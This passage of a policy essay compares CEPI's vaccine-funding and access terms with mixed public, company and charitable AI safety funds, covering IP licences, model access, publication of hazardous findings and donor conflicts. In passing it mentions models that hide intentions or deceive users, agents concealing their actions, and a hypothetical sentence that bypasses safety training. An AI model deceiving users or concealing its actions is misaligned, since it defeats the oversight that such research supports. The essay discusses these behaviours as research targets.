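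CEPI listed other gaps in August. Governments and companies still had to settle who would pay if a vaccine injured someone, and a manufacturer may refuse to ship doses until they do. Displaced people and refugees needed special arrangements. CEPI and its partners planned to publish a roadmap for these problems, but contracts between CEPI and developers don't cover most of them.

### Who buys the vaccine after the trial

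Gavi believes uncertain demand has discouraged manufacturers from working on the rarer Ebola viruses, according to The Standard's *Race Against Ebola*. In response, Gavi had made up to $40 million available by August to speed up access to trial doses and encourage later purchases, and it has since committed to buying 1.5 million doses.

How many doses that money can buy depends on the price. Gavi provided $7 million for Ervebo doses sent to the DRC, 20,000 of them for a trial and 50,000 for health workers. That is $100 a dose if the money covers all 70,000, or $140 if it covers only the 50,000 for health workers. At $100 a dose, 1.5 million doses of a Bundibugyo vaccine would cost $150 million, nearly four times what Gavi had set aside by August.

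The Oxford vaccine could be much cheaper. It uses the same technology as the AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine, for which COVAX paid around $2.50 a dose. At that price 1.5 million doses would cost $3.75 million, but this estimate is too low because AstraZeneca could spread its fixed costs over billions of doses. The true cost is probably between the two figures, and CEPI's right to check production costs would help to establish it.

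MSF raised the issue of price again when the Oxford vaccine entered the Tumaini trial, which MSF is helping to run with its own money. It called for prices that reflect manufacturing costs plus a reasonable margin, AP reported. CEPI also says it wants this kind of cost-plus pricing.

Gavi's promise to buy vaccines gives manufacturers a reason to keep production lines open when there is no outbreak. Access terms such as price clauses protect the buyer but don't give manufacturers that reason. Gavi wants to create a lasting market for Bundibugyo vaccines, and it already manages an Ebola vaccine stockpile, though only for the Zaire species. A similar promise to buy chikungunya vaccine might have persuaded Serum and Valneva to keep their agreement.

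### Stronger promises from Moderna

Moderna offers the best comparison between CEPI's old and new agreements with a large company. In 2020, Moderna accepted $1 million for its COVID-19 vaccine under an agreement that left the details of access for later. Its 2026 agreement, worth up to $50 million, includes a promise to supply a minimum number of doses.

Moderna also had less choice. It stopped investing in late-stage trials of vaccines for infectious diseases earlier in 2026, after US health agencies turned against vaccines, according to BioSpace's *Moderna partners with CEPI on Ebola vaccine efforts amid outbreak in Africa*. Promising to sell a Bundibugyo vaccine cheaply also costs Moderna little, because few rich buyers want one. The agreement therefore does not prove that large companies have become more willing to accept CEPI's terms when they have something to lose.

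Moderna's bird flu vaccine is a harder test of CEPI's access policy because every country would want it in a flu pandemic, much as they wanted COVID-19 vaccines. According to the investment site Zacks, CEPI agreed to provide up to $54.3 million towards the phase 3 trial, and Moderna agreed in return to reserve 20% of the vaccine's manufacturing capacity for affordable supply to low- and middle-income countries if a pandemic occurs. CEPI obtained this commitment for less than a tenth of the $700 million that the US government had cancelled. It probably could not have obtained it while the government was still paying.

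This is a much stronger commitment than Moderna made in 2020, and it grows with the company's output. If Moderna could make 500 million doses a year, poorer countries would have a claim on 100 million. That is still a small share for countries with more than four-fifths of the world's people, and the commitment again promises "affordable" doses without specifying a price.

The timing of deliveries may matter even more than the share reserved. If the reservation applies every month, poorer countries would receive two million of the first ten million doses, enough to start vaccinating nurses and doctors immediately. If it applies only to the year's total, Moderna could fill every rich country's order first and still keep its promise.

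## AI safety funds that mix public, company and charitable money

AI safety researchers look for ways to make AI systems behave as people intend, keep them under human control, and find out whether they are dangerous before people rely on them. Once somebody publishes a good method, every developer can use it and people everywhere are safer, so whoever paid for the work gets only a small part of the benefit.

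Each government can therefore leave others to pay, as it can with epidemic vaccines. But AI companies do profit from some safety work, because customers avoid systems that ignore their instructions. Companies are more likely to neglect research that helps competitors as much as themselves, or that might show their own product isn't ready for release.

The clearest examples of mixed funds for this research are the Alignment Project, led by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and the AI Safety Fund, run by an association of AI companies. The larger of the two has about £27 million ($36 million). CEPI raised almost sixty times as much for 2022–2026.

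### Who pays and who chooses

The AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. New donors had raised the total to £27 million by February 2026, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of that, about a fifth. The other donors include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Canadian and Australian public bodies, and charitable funders such as Schmidt Sciences.

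The Alignment Project pools its money less fully than CEPI does. Under the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each donor may score applications by its own criteria, and donors set extra terms for companies that apply. An awardee's host institution then signs an agreement with "the funder(s)", according to the institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). Letting donors keep their own criteria and terms probably made them easier to recruit, since a ministry and a venture investor did not have to agree on everything. It also means two awardees from the same round may have agreed to different terms.

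The length of a project also depends on who funds it. AISI recommended 4 to 6 months for projects it funds directly and 6 to 24 months for the Alignment Project in general. This may be because AISI planned to announce awards in November, so the shorter projects would end around the close of the British financial year.

More than 800 teams applied. AISI shortlisted 101 and gave each a research sponsor, who helped improve the proposal but did not sit on the final panel. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the proposals, and 60 won grants. The recipients include the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who study rules and incentives for AI systems, and LawZero, a non-profit building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

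The AI Security Institute (AISI) said in February that the next round would open in the summer. By August it had closed applications and considered a similar programme in 2026 "unlikely", though it expected to run other academic grants, according to *The Alignment Project*. CEPI's awardees can at least expect another fundraising round, but a university that hires three people for an alignment project has no such assurance.

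The AI Safety Fund is older, and companies have more control over it. It began in October 2023 and has raised over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and four philanthropic donors, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The four companies founded the Forum, an industry association that works on safety. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran the fund at first. A committee of independent experts, company experts and experienced grant-makers was to advise the fund, according to the Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*.

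Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund directly since then. In December the Forum announced grants totalling more than $5 million to eleven new recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals (the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*). It intends to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks. The change of manager removed the only organisation between the donor companies and the researchers, although the reason for the change was harmless.

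Current AI, a non-profit, is much larger and only partly about safety. France put in €100 million, and other backers include the Ford and MacArthur foundations, Google DeepMind and the software company Salesforce. Current AI has more than $400 million in total commitments and hopes to mobilise $2.5 billion over five years, according to The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*. Current AI's chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, says its backers expect no return.

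Current AI aims to give the public an alternative to commercial AI. Its *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) promises wider access to datasets and investment in open-source tools. Fortune (2025) reported that President Macron also spoke of giving partners computing power. A dataset in a neglected language may be a good use of public money, but it does not show whether a powerful model will deceive its users. Current AI is therefore better evidence that governments, companies and foundations will fund AI work together than that they will fund safety research on this scale.

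### Donors on the other side of the grant

Unlike CEPI, the AI funds take money from the companies whose products their researchers study, and those companies may also supply what the researchers need.

AWS, for example, contributed £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). If that amount counts towards the £15 million at launch, a third of the original fund could be spent only on AWS's own services. The credits are still valuable, because many universities cannot afford the machines for large experiments. Applicants can also ask for dedicated hardware when a project requires extra security.

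Credits for using a company's models create a stronger dependence. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Anthropic and AWS would both provide computing resources. The Alignment Project now offers credits for API access, which lets researchers query a model that the company runs on its own machines.

Suppose a researcher has a £300,000 grant, a third of it in such credits, to test whether a donor's model hides its intentions. If the donor withdraws access to the model, she still has £200,000 but can't run the test. The donor may also be able to see her results early without a contractual right to them, because a company that runs a model can normally see users' prompts and the model's responses.

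The AI Safety Fund has this problem in nearly every project. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), a call for biosecurity research, required projects to focus on the most advanced general models or related tools, and the four donor companies make many of those models. The call described the fund as independent of its donors and open to applicants who criticise them. That protects critics when they apply for grants, but only a model's owner could assure them of continued access to it after they publish an embarrassing result.

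The Alignment Project accepts companies, and its published eligibility rules do not exclude donors, so a donor company could apparently also receive a grant. The AI Safety Fund accepts "for-profit mission-driven entities" and applies a conflict-of-interest policy. A grant of £1 million would matter little to Microsoft, so grants to start-ups in which a donor holds shares are probably the more realistic concern.

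Some of the Alignment Project's advisers also have ties to AI companies or grant recipients. Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, and Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, which won a grant. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* also lists a Google DeepMind scientist as an adviser, although Google is not on the list of donors.

These ties do not show that anyone steered an award. AISI told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage of review, and the field is so small that a board without any ties would lack some of its best researchers. But the government says the advisory board leads the project, while the guidance for applicants does not define the board's role in selection, so outsiders cannot tell whether Bengio had any say in the decision on LawZero's application.

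### Who can use the results

Alignment Project awardees own the IP they create with their grants, and the Project gets a worldwide, royalty-free licence that it can pass on to others. The AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this licence "irrecoverable", presumably meaning "irrevocable". Unlike CEPI's public health licence, the Project's licence has no published conditions that must be met before it can be used, so AISI could give a new monitoring tool to every AI developer as soon as the researchers finish it.

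AISI could ask for so much because most applicants had little to lose and it could replace any who refused. A university that studies how models deceive people usually has no product to protect, and more than 800 applicants competed for 60 grants. AISI told applicants that the funding agreement was typically not negotiable, which is what vaccine companies complained about in CEPI's first policy. The number of applicants shows that researchers will accept such terms, but not what a leading AI company would accept for IP it already uses in its products.

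The short published rule covers IP "developed using the fund" but does not mention background IP. If a university uses its grant to improve a monitoring program it already owned, a company with a sublicence from AISI may still need the university's permission to run the improved version.

It is also unclear who holds the licence, because "The Alignment Project" is the name of a coalition, much as COVAX was. If all the donors hold it, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic can use the results for free. If only the British government holds it, those companies need a sublicence or a deal with the awardee. The difference may not matter to a mathematician, but a start-up that hopes to sell safety software to those companies would lose its main customers if they could already use it for free.

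Start-ups may get different terms. The Alignment Project can offer them venture capital, which an investor provides in return for shares. A venture investor wants customers to pay for the software, which is harder if AISI has a free licence that it can pass on to anyone. The published answers allow expectations on commercial use to differ between funding sources but don't specify them.

The guidance does not limit the licence to safety work either. A method for finding the training examples that teach a model to deceive might also find examples that make it better at programming. A developer could then use publicly funded research to build a more capable system, which some donors would welcome and others would not.

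The AI Safety Fund's 2024 call took a simpler approach by favouring open-source licences, which let anybody use and adapt the work. The call left ownership to a separate grant agreement, but ownership matters less if everyone is allowed to use the result. Open release also prevents a donor from getting privileged use of a tool, though it suits software better than findings that could help someone do harm.

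If a project stops early, AISI can end the funding or ask for part of it back, but its guidance does not mention a right to take over the work. AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, whereas CEPI paid CureVac six months in advance. Paying in arrears limits AISI's losses, but it means a small non-profit has to cover the first salaries itself. AISI may allow one advance payment in exceptional cases.

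### Publication and dangerous findings

The Alignment Project's published guidance does not give awardees a general right to publish. AISI told applicants that it would decide restrictions case by case, depending on the project and the donor, and advised them to clarify any requirements with the funder "before disseminating results". This leaves unclear whether the funder could block publication or would only need to be consulted, a difference that matters to researchers deciding whether to apply.

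Some flexibility over when to publish is necessary because the programme accepts research into new threats. Suppose a team finds a sentence that bypasses the safety training of five widely used models. Publishing it at once would warn users but also help anyone who wants to misuse the models. Waiting sixty days would give the developers time to fix the fault. A developer about to list on the stock market would have its own reasons to prefer six months. If that developer is also the donor and delays are decided case by case, the researcher has no fixed limit to cite when she refuses.

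Publishing a biosecurity test can be dangerous. One topic in the AI Safety Fund's call was whether language models know where laboratories store dangerous pathogens and how someone could get around the restrictions on them. Publishing all the questions and correct answers would give readers the information that researchers hope the models lack.

The fund therefore required each proposal to include a protocol for handling security-sensitive findings, including unexpected ones, and allowed limited access if the applicant could justify it. This is the best rule in either fund's public documents, because the researcher and the fund must discuss the danger before there is a result to dispute. The call did not specify who decides if they later disagree.

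The table compares the two funds' published terms. "Not stated" means the guidance or call has no rule on the matter, though a signed agreement may contain one.

| Question | Alignment Project, guidance of 2025 | AI Safety Fund, call of November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns project IP? | The awardee | Left to the grant agreement |
| Which licence must the awardee give? | Royalty-free, worldwide licence to the Project, with a right to sublicense | Open-source licence preferred |
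| What about background IP? | Not stated | Not stated |
| When must results appear? | No deadline stated; final report due at the end | No deadline stated; plan for peer feedback required |
| Do donors see results early? | AISI usually holds monthly calls; other donors not stated | Not stated |
| Can a donor delay publication? | Case by case | Not stated |
| What happens to hazardous findings? | No general rule stated | Protocol required in the proposal; limited access possible |
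| Can a donor company win a grant? | Companies eligible; no bar on donors stated | Some companies eligible; conflict-of-interest policy applies |

A company can promise more than this. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026), OpenAI committed $2 million in November 2026 to an international research network on AI and children, and the research teams keep control of their conclusions and publish negative or inconclusive findings. Studies of children are less likely to produce instructions for an attack, so this promise was easier to make. But much alignment research is equally harmless, and neither mixed fund makes the same promise in the documents compared above.

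### New company money in late 2026

In September 2026, leaders of several AI companies called for slower development of the most powerful systems. The plans that followed are more about standards and company conduct than shared research funding. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working on a standards body modelled on the organisation that oversees American brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies want to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

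Six companies also signed a White House accord that month. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments on safety practices, none of which creates a research fund. Standards and research depend on each other, since a standard can require a company to test for deception only if a reliable test exists. Neither plan settles who should pay to develop one.

In October, Anthropic said it would commit 5% of its shares to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, if its stockholders approve. This would not be a mixed fund. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* gives Anthropic's valuation as nearly $1 trillion, which would make the shares worth about $50 billion, well over a thousand times the Alignment Project's budget. Anthropic gave the effect of AI on workers as an example of what the fund might address, and it has not promised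 any of the money for safety research.

The fund would be an entity within Anthropic, and the company has not yet said who will choose the beneficiaries. Governments and foundations would have no obvious role. If even 1% of the fund, or $500 million, went to outside safety research, that would be far more than the existing mixed funds provide, and Anthropic would have more influence over the field than all of those funds' donors combined.

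Charitable money is not fully separate from company money either. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) links the next wave of safety funding from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, to the stock market listings of AI companies. Coefficient Giving already supports Redwood Research, which helped investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant, which is about as large as the whole Alignment Project.

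If an AI safety fund has government, company and charitable donors, and the charity's wealth depends on AI shares, a fall in share prices could reduce company and charitable donations at the same time. The charity could also have a financial interest in the companies its researchers criticise. The Gates Foundation and Wellcome give CEPI money that does not depend on whether a particular vaccine company does well, but an AI safety fund cannot assume the same of its donors.

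### Health partnerships as a model for AI

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described a "Frontier AI Collaborative", a partnership between governments and companies that would help poorer countries obtain advanced AI. The Collaborative would pool money, buy or develop AI systems, and help people use them. The paper compared it with two health partnerships, Gavi and the Global Fund, which pays for the prevention and treatment of AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria.

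They also raised the main objections to it. A country without reliable electricity or trained staff may gain little from access to a model, much as a vaccine does little good without clinics. A partnership that spreads powerful AI may also spread its dangerous uses. Gavi does not have the second problem, because nobody can use a measles vaccine as a weapon.

For safety research itself, Ho and colleagues proposed a different kind of institution. Their "AI Safety Project" would resemble CERN, the international physics laboratory, by bringing leading researchers together, and would give them computing power and access to advanced models. They warned that it might draw safety researchers away from the companies building the most powerful systems, where their work could have more effect. They also expected companies to hesitate to give outsiders deep access to their models, for commercial and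 security reasons. The Alignment Project avoids drawing researchers away by paying them where they already work, but API credits solve only part of the access problem, because many experiments require access to a model's inner workings as well as its answers.

A year later the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, issued a *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). It called on states, philanthropists and companies to finance independent safety and verification research through global funds, which should grow to a significant fraction of global spending on AI research and development. The mix of donors resembles CEPI's, though the statement does not present CEPI as its model. It leaves open who would own the results and whether contributing companies could see them first.

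The strongest reason to doubt the comparison with CEPI is that the bargaining positions are nearly reversed. A small vaccine company needs CEPI's money, but a leading AI company does not need £1 million from the Alignment Project, and the Project's researchers may need that company's models. CEPI was in a similarly weak position with Moderna in 2020.

The comparison with CEPI works better for the universities, non-profits and start-ups that do much of the research these funds support. They need the money, apply before anyone knows what they will find, and have already accepted a broad licence as a condition of funding. A fund mostly wants the largest companies, which are also its donors, to give researchers access to their models and let them publish what they find.

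## How an AI safety fund could handle intellectual property and access to results

Much of what CEPI bargains for concerns scarce vaccine doses, each of which can go to only one person. But a thousand developers can use the same method for detecting deception in an AI model at once, and extra copies cost almost nothing, so the price of a copy hardly matters for an AI safety fund.

A free method can still be useless to most people. The company that developed it may keep it secret, or publish it without the practical details needed to make it work. Running it may take more computing power than a university can afford, or require access to a model that its owner lets nobody inspect. *Intellectual Property Rights and Access in Crisis*, a study of the COVID-19 pandemic, similarly concludes that opening up an invention is not enough to let people build on it if they lack the technical capacity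 and know-how.

An AI safety fund would therefore keep some of CEPI's terms, change others and drop a few. CEPI wrote them for vaccines, so how they would work for AI must be inferred. Researchers and funders have already proposed or tried some of them there.

### Prices and reserved capacity

Price limits are unnecessary for anything people can copy, but they still make sense for a service. Suppose a non-profit tests models for dangerous behaviour and charges for each run, keeping the questions private because publishing them would spoil the test. If each run costs $3,000 in computing, a limit of cost plus 10% would let it charge $3,300. The fund could check that cost more easily than CEPI can check the cost of a vaccine, since most of it appears on one cloud computing bill.

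For an AI safety fund, the equivalent of CEPI's supply commitments would be promises of computing time and access to models. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) raises the question of how to share such access fairly, without deepening existing inequalities between researchers. Moderna promised to reserve a fifth of its bird flu vaccine capacity for poorer countries, and a company that donates computing time could similarly reserve a fifth of it for teams outside the richest universities. The reservation should apply every month, because a team that gets all its hours just before its grant ends cannot do much with them.

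Halabi and colleagues found that CEPI set different terms for vaccine developers than for Dynavax, which made an adjuvant, and Stevanato, which made vials. A cloud company that only supplies computing likewise needs no clause on project IP, but it should promise not to cut off the supply halfway through a project or read the researchers' files.

CEPI claims a share of the commercial benefits from work it funds. For most AI safety grants, such a claim is probably not worth the time it takes to negotiate, because a university that publishes its method will earn little from it. The claim makes more sense for a start-up that sells software developed with public money.

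### Model weights and internal code

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has a copy can run the model, remove its safeguards and train it further. The weights may be a leading AI company's most valuable asset, and no ordinary safety grant would persuade the company to hand them over. CEPI had a milder version of this problem with CureVac, which kept its method for designing genetic sequences and promised to do the design work itself.

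The fund should therefore change CEPI's background IP term to ask for use of the model rather than a copy. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes a range of access, from black-box access, which shows researchers only the model's answers, to white-box access, which lets them examine and alter its internal workings. A team can measure how often a model lies to customers from its answers alone, but has to see the model's calculations to look for internal signs of a lie. According to the paper, companies' ordinary interfaces in 2024 did not give deep enough access for much of this research.

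Supervised access is the simplest arrangement. The AI company Thinking Machines, for example, offers outside researchers up to six months of model access with support and scheduled check-ins, according to its *Safety Research Grants*. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes sandboxes, closed environments where researchers can work with a model without accessing its weights. It also suggests letting only credentialed researchers download some powerful models. A company can keep its IP under such arrangements, though *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* notes that this may take carefully designed protocols.

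Six months of access is too short for many alignment projects, which can last two years. The company can also end access when it dislikes the findings. A funding contract could guarantee access for the whole project and for six months after publication, so that a second team can repeat the experiment. The company could end access early only for reasons listed in the contract, such as a security breach, and an embarrassing result would not be one of them.

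A shared research interface goes further by letting researchers experiment on a model without needing its weights or expensive machines. With the system described in *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), a researcher writes an experiment on her own computer, including any changes she wants to make inside the model, and a shared service runs it. The service works with open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights, but does not give access to closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude.

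A company could run a similar interface on its own machines, and a fund could pay to build it once for all its awardees. The company would have to limit how much internal data researchers can take away, because enough of it might help someone copy the model. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* lists how the depth of access affects that risk among its unsolved questions.

A narrow licence can work for internal code, which is easier to share than weights. If a company's monitoring tool relies on three of its internal programs, other developers need permission to use those programs with the tool, but they do not need the code that trains the company's models. CEPI's *Annex A*, which contains terms of its contract with Valneva, similarly limits CEPI's rights to what relates to developing, making and supplying the funded product, including improvements that exist when CEPI first becomes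 entitled to use its licence. With a cut-off date of this kind, a company does not have to hand over every later improvement, but it also cannot offer only the version that existed when it signed.

CEPI's contract with CureVac also gives the company the permanent right to use, for any purpose, improvements that CEPI or its contractors make to the vaccine or the manufacturing system. An AI safety fund could promise a company the same rights to improvements to the company's tool. The fund would give up little, and the promise would reassure a company that fears rivals will improve its work and keep it from using the improvements.

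### Who owns the results and who can use them

An AI safety fund can leave project IP with its awardees. CEPI does this on condition that awardees manage the IP with access in mind, according to SPARC's *CEPI’s Equitable Access Policies Address Global Health Inequities*. Universities and start-ups are used to owning their inventions, and the fund would otherwise need staff to manage patents and code. The fund still has to decide who else can use those patents and code.

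Public release is the best default for proofs, research methods and most software. The *Grant Giving Policy* of OMSF, a small science funder, requires permissive open-source licences for all new software. According to the grants listing Granted AI, the US programme AI Forge will fund university work on AI interpretability, control and robustness, and expects participants to share their IP with one another, preferably through open-source licences. This is less open, because a team could share only with other participants and leave developers outside the programme without access.

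Offering every developer a non-exclusive licence suits a start-up that needs income, or a tool that could do harm if misused. The owner offers everyone the same terms and can charge for installation and support. The fund can also have the owner withdraw the licence from a developer that misuses the tool, which is impossible once the code is public. But someone has to process the licence requests, and a small university team may not have the time.

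If the awardee keeps control of a tool, the fund should attach conditions. It could require the awardee to answer licence requests within 30 days, refuse exclusive deals and pass both conditions on to any buyer. Without the last requirement, a leading developer could buy a start-up and withdraw a safety tool that its competitors rely on.

The awardee must also hold the rights it promises to license. CureVac had to make sure staff and subcontractors transferred their rights in the project's results to the company. In AI research, a doctoral student or a volunteer programmer may own part of the code. The awardee should collect everyone's agreement before work begins, because one missing permission can hold up the whole tool's release.

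Open results, such as a method for tracing the effects of training examples, may also help companies build more capable AI, which is a serious objection to publishing everything. Once results are public, a licence limiting them to safety work would not prevent this. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but people allegedly used them that way anyway, according to *Beyond the Binary*. A limit works better when a known company has signed a contract, though the fund cannot easily see what that company does during training.

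The fund therefore has to weigh the two effects before it releases a method. If the leading developers probably know the method already, publishing it mostly helps safety researchers elsewhere, and perhaps companies that are further behind. If the method is new and would improve capabilities much more than safety, the fund should hold it back. But the objection does not justify leaving such a method with the company that developed it, because that company can also use it to build a more capable system.

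### Taking over abandoned tools and test sets

Step-in rights are worth keeping for software and for test sets, the fixed collections of tasks that researchers use to compare models. A test set needs maintenance after the grant ends, because a model trained on its questions may score well without having the ability they are supposed to measure. Somebody must keep some questions private and write new ones, and a university team may stop doing this when its main researcher leaves for a company.

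In 2018, vaccine companies feared that CEPI could take over a project without cause. An AI safety fund could avoid that fear with triggers that both sides can check:

- The awardee closes or tells the fund that it is stopping work.
- The tool no longer works on current models, and the awardee does not repair it within 90 days of a written request.
- The awardee refuses a licence request that meets the published terms.
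- The private test questions leak, and the awardee does not replace them within six months.

As in CureVac's contract, scientific failure would not be a trigger. If a method did not work, the awardee would only have to publish the negative result. The fund can also drop CureVac's trigger for high production costs. An emergency trigger would still be useful, for instance if several companies urgently needed a monitoring tool after a serious AI incident and the awardee could not supply it. The fund could then license the tool to them until the incident was over.

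A new team needs know-how to take over a piece of software, though it doesn't need a factory. CureVac has to update its technical instructions when it asks CEPI for money. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants*, the institute's Challenge Fund, a smaller grant programme for AI security research, pays monthly in arrears after milestone reports. A fund that pays this way could ask for the latest code and instructions with each report and have a neutral custodian store any private test questions. Before the final payment, someone outside the project should install the tool using only the written instructions, to check that they are complete.

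The fund must also set aside money to pay programmers, because a licence to use a tool doesn't fund its maintenance. A 5% reserve on a $1 million grant would provide $50,000, perhaps enough for several months of maintenance while the fund looks for an organisation to take over the tool permanently.

### What CEPI's Biosecurity Policy offers as a model

CEPI published its first Biosecurity Policy in early 2026. According to Shallcross and Hebbeler's *Strengthening biosecurity and biosafety oversight*, the policy sets requirements for awardees and partners in nine areas. Awardees must assess the risks of their work, protect sensitive data, plan for emergencies and check whether an experiment could produce a virus with greater epidemic potential. CEPI had already been funding research for nine years, so it applied the policy first to new awardees while it worked with existing partners. An AI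 safety fund can avoid this transition by including such rules in its first contracts.

The policy also covers AI tools that CEPI funds for vaccine research. Before CEPI decides whether to fund a tool, the applicant completes a form, *AI tool risk identification* (2026). On a scale of 1 to 4, she scores how much the tool would help an expert cause harm, how much it would lower the barrier for a non-expert, and how independently it operates. Another score, from 1 to 5, compares the benefits with the risks. She then scores the risk that remains after safeguards and chooses between fully open code, an open interface and an interface for approved users only. She has to justify choosing fully open code.

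CEPI's biosecurity and technical staff review the form. They can ask for more information, reject the project, refer it to CEPI's governing bodies, approve it in principle with extra oversight, or accept it as it stands. CEPI may require outside experts to evaluate tools with a high or uncertain risk. It can also pay for safety measures, so applicants who report risks honestly bear less of the expense.

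An AI safety fund could copy most of this, especially the timing, because a researcher who has not yet received the money or found anything has less reason to resist a safety measure than one with a paper ready to submit. But applicants score their own tools, and CEPI gives no formula for turning the scores into an overall rating, so two reviewers could reach different decisions from the same answers. A fund should publish a few hypothetical cases with the decision it would make in each, so that applicants know how it uses the scores.

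CEPI faces a related question with its Pandemic Preparedness Engine, a planned AI platform for designing vaccines. Carter and Olsen write in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine* that users of the platform's riskier tools will have to pass stricter checks, and they want CEPI to define clear, objective criteria for access in advance. Participants at a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026 added that decisions about whom to trust should consider local circumstances. Limiting access to researchers at well-known universities would be objective, but it would exclude many competent researchers in Africa.

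Funders can also set such rules jointly. The Nuclear Threat Initiative led work on biosecurity guidance under the International Bio Funders' Compact, though publication did not mean that every signatory had formally endorsed the text (NTI, 2026). A similar guide for AI safety funders would stop a team with a risky project from choosing the funder with the weakest rules. The guide should be easy to update. In July 2026 the White House approved a new policy on high-risk biological research, replacing one that was only two years old (ASPR, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026).

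### Three classes of release

Unlike CEPI's AI tools, most safety results help people defend against a danger, so keeping them secret usually leaves people less protected. The fund should therefore reverse CEPI's approach and require a reason for withholding a result rather than for publishing it. The table sets out a possible scheme, with illustrative time limits.

| Class | Typical results | Who receives them | Longest delay |
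|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | Proofs, research methods, negative results, most software | Everyone | 30 days after the team finishes its report |
| Share | A weakness that several models have and that developers can fix | All affected developers and the relevant government bodies, on the same day | 90 days, then everyone |
| Withhold for a time | Details that would help someone cause serious harm and that no available fix makes safe | Only the people working on a defence | Six months, renewable after a new review |

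A project can produce results in all three classes. A team might publish the finding that a type of safeguard often fails, send developers the examples that defeat it, and withhold the few details that remain dangerous after developers repair the safeguard. Classifying the project as a whole would either release too much or hide the general finding, which other researchers need.

The fund must share its reports with every affected developer, whether or not the developer donates. If donors heard first, they could fix their products while their competitors remained exposed, so a donation would buy a commercial advantage. Small developers may also need technical help, since they often have no security team to act on a report.

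When the fund withholds a result, it should publish a notice giving the result's general subject and the date of the next review. The notice lets other researchers ask for access and makes it harder for the fund to forget the result. In rare cases even the subject might reveal too much, and the fund could delay the notice.

### Who decides and who hears appeals

Funders already differ on who makes this decision. The Gates Foundation expects grantees to post papers promptly as preprints, before peer review, unless the grantee decides that ethical, safety or other concerns make this inappropriate. CEPI keeps more control over its AI tools and can require restricted access. Leaving the choice to researchers protects them from a donor who dislikes the findings, but a researcher can misjudge a danger or cite safety to avoid publishing a disappointing result.

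An AI safety fund could combine the two. The researcher would propose a class for each result, and a release officer would have ten working days to accept or question it. If the officer did not respond in time, the researcher could publish an ordinary result, but one she had marked as hazardous would stay private until someone had examined it. The external review of CEPI's COVID-19 agreements recommended a similar post, an officer for open access, though mainly to check that partners published.

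If the two disagreed, a panel of one safety researcher, one security specialist and one member of a public body would decide. None of them could work for a donor or hold shares in an affected developer. Donors could tell the panel how long a repair would take, since they know their own systems best, but would not vote.

Appeals should go to people who did not make the first decision. CEPI's form for AI tools does not mention appeals, and the current terms of CEPI's Equitable Access Committee do not assign them to the committee. The UK AI Security Institute's *Example of DSIT AISI Grant Funding Agreement* has a place for escalation contacts. Those contacts may resolve a late payment, but a researcher who objects to a publication ban needs someone independent of the fund. Two or three retired judges or senior scientists, on call and paid by the case, would be enough for a small fund.

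The appeal also needs a deadline, perhaps 30 days. CureVac's contract sets a deadline for arbitration and lets CEPI use its licence in an outbreak while the dispute continues. Similarly, the fund could give developers and governments the details of a dangerous weakness at once, so that repairs could begin during the appeal. The appeal would decide only the date of publication. A government could still use its secrecy laws to restrict a result, because a funding contract cannot override them.

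### A company decides whether to sign

Companies may refuse to take part if the terms are too strict, as CEPI said vaccine companies had done. Whether they do depends on what each term costs them and how much the fund pays. A company should sign if:

G + B > K + T

Here *G* is the grant, *B* the private benefit the company expects from the project, *K* the cost of doing the work, and *T* the cost of the access terms.

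In an invented example, a leading AI company considers a $10 million project to build a tool that detects when AI agents conceal their actions. It expects a private benefit of $9 million, mainly from safer products. Without a grant it would lose $1 million, so it does not start. If the fund pays $2 million, the company can accept grant terms that cost it less than $1 million. If the fund pays $8 million, that limit rises to $7 million.

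| Term (invented costs) | Cost to the company | Fund pays $2 million | Fund pays $8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish results under the three classes | $0.3 million | Survives | Survives |
| Allow a takeover if the company abandons the tool | $0.2 million | Survives | Survives |
| License the tool to all developers after two years | $0.4 million | Survives | Replaced by an immediate licence |
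| License the tool to all developers at once | $1.5 million | Fails | Survives |
| License the internal code that the tool needs | $2.0 million | Fails | Survives |
| Give outside researchers supervised access to the model | $1.2 million | Fails | Survives |
| Hand over the model's weights | $50 million | Fails | Fails |
| **Total of the surviving terms** | | **$0.9 million** | **$5.2 million** |

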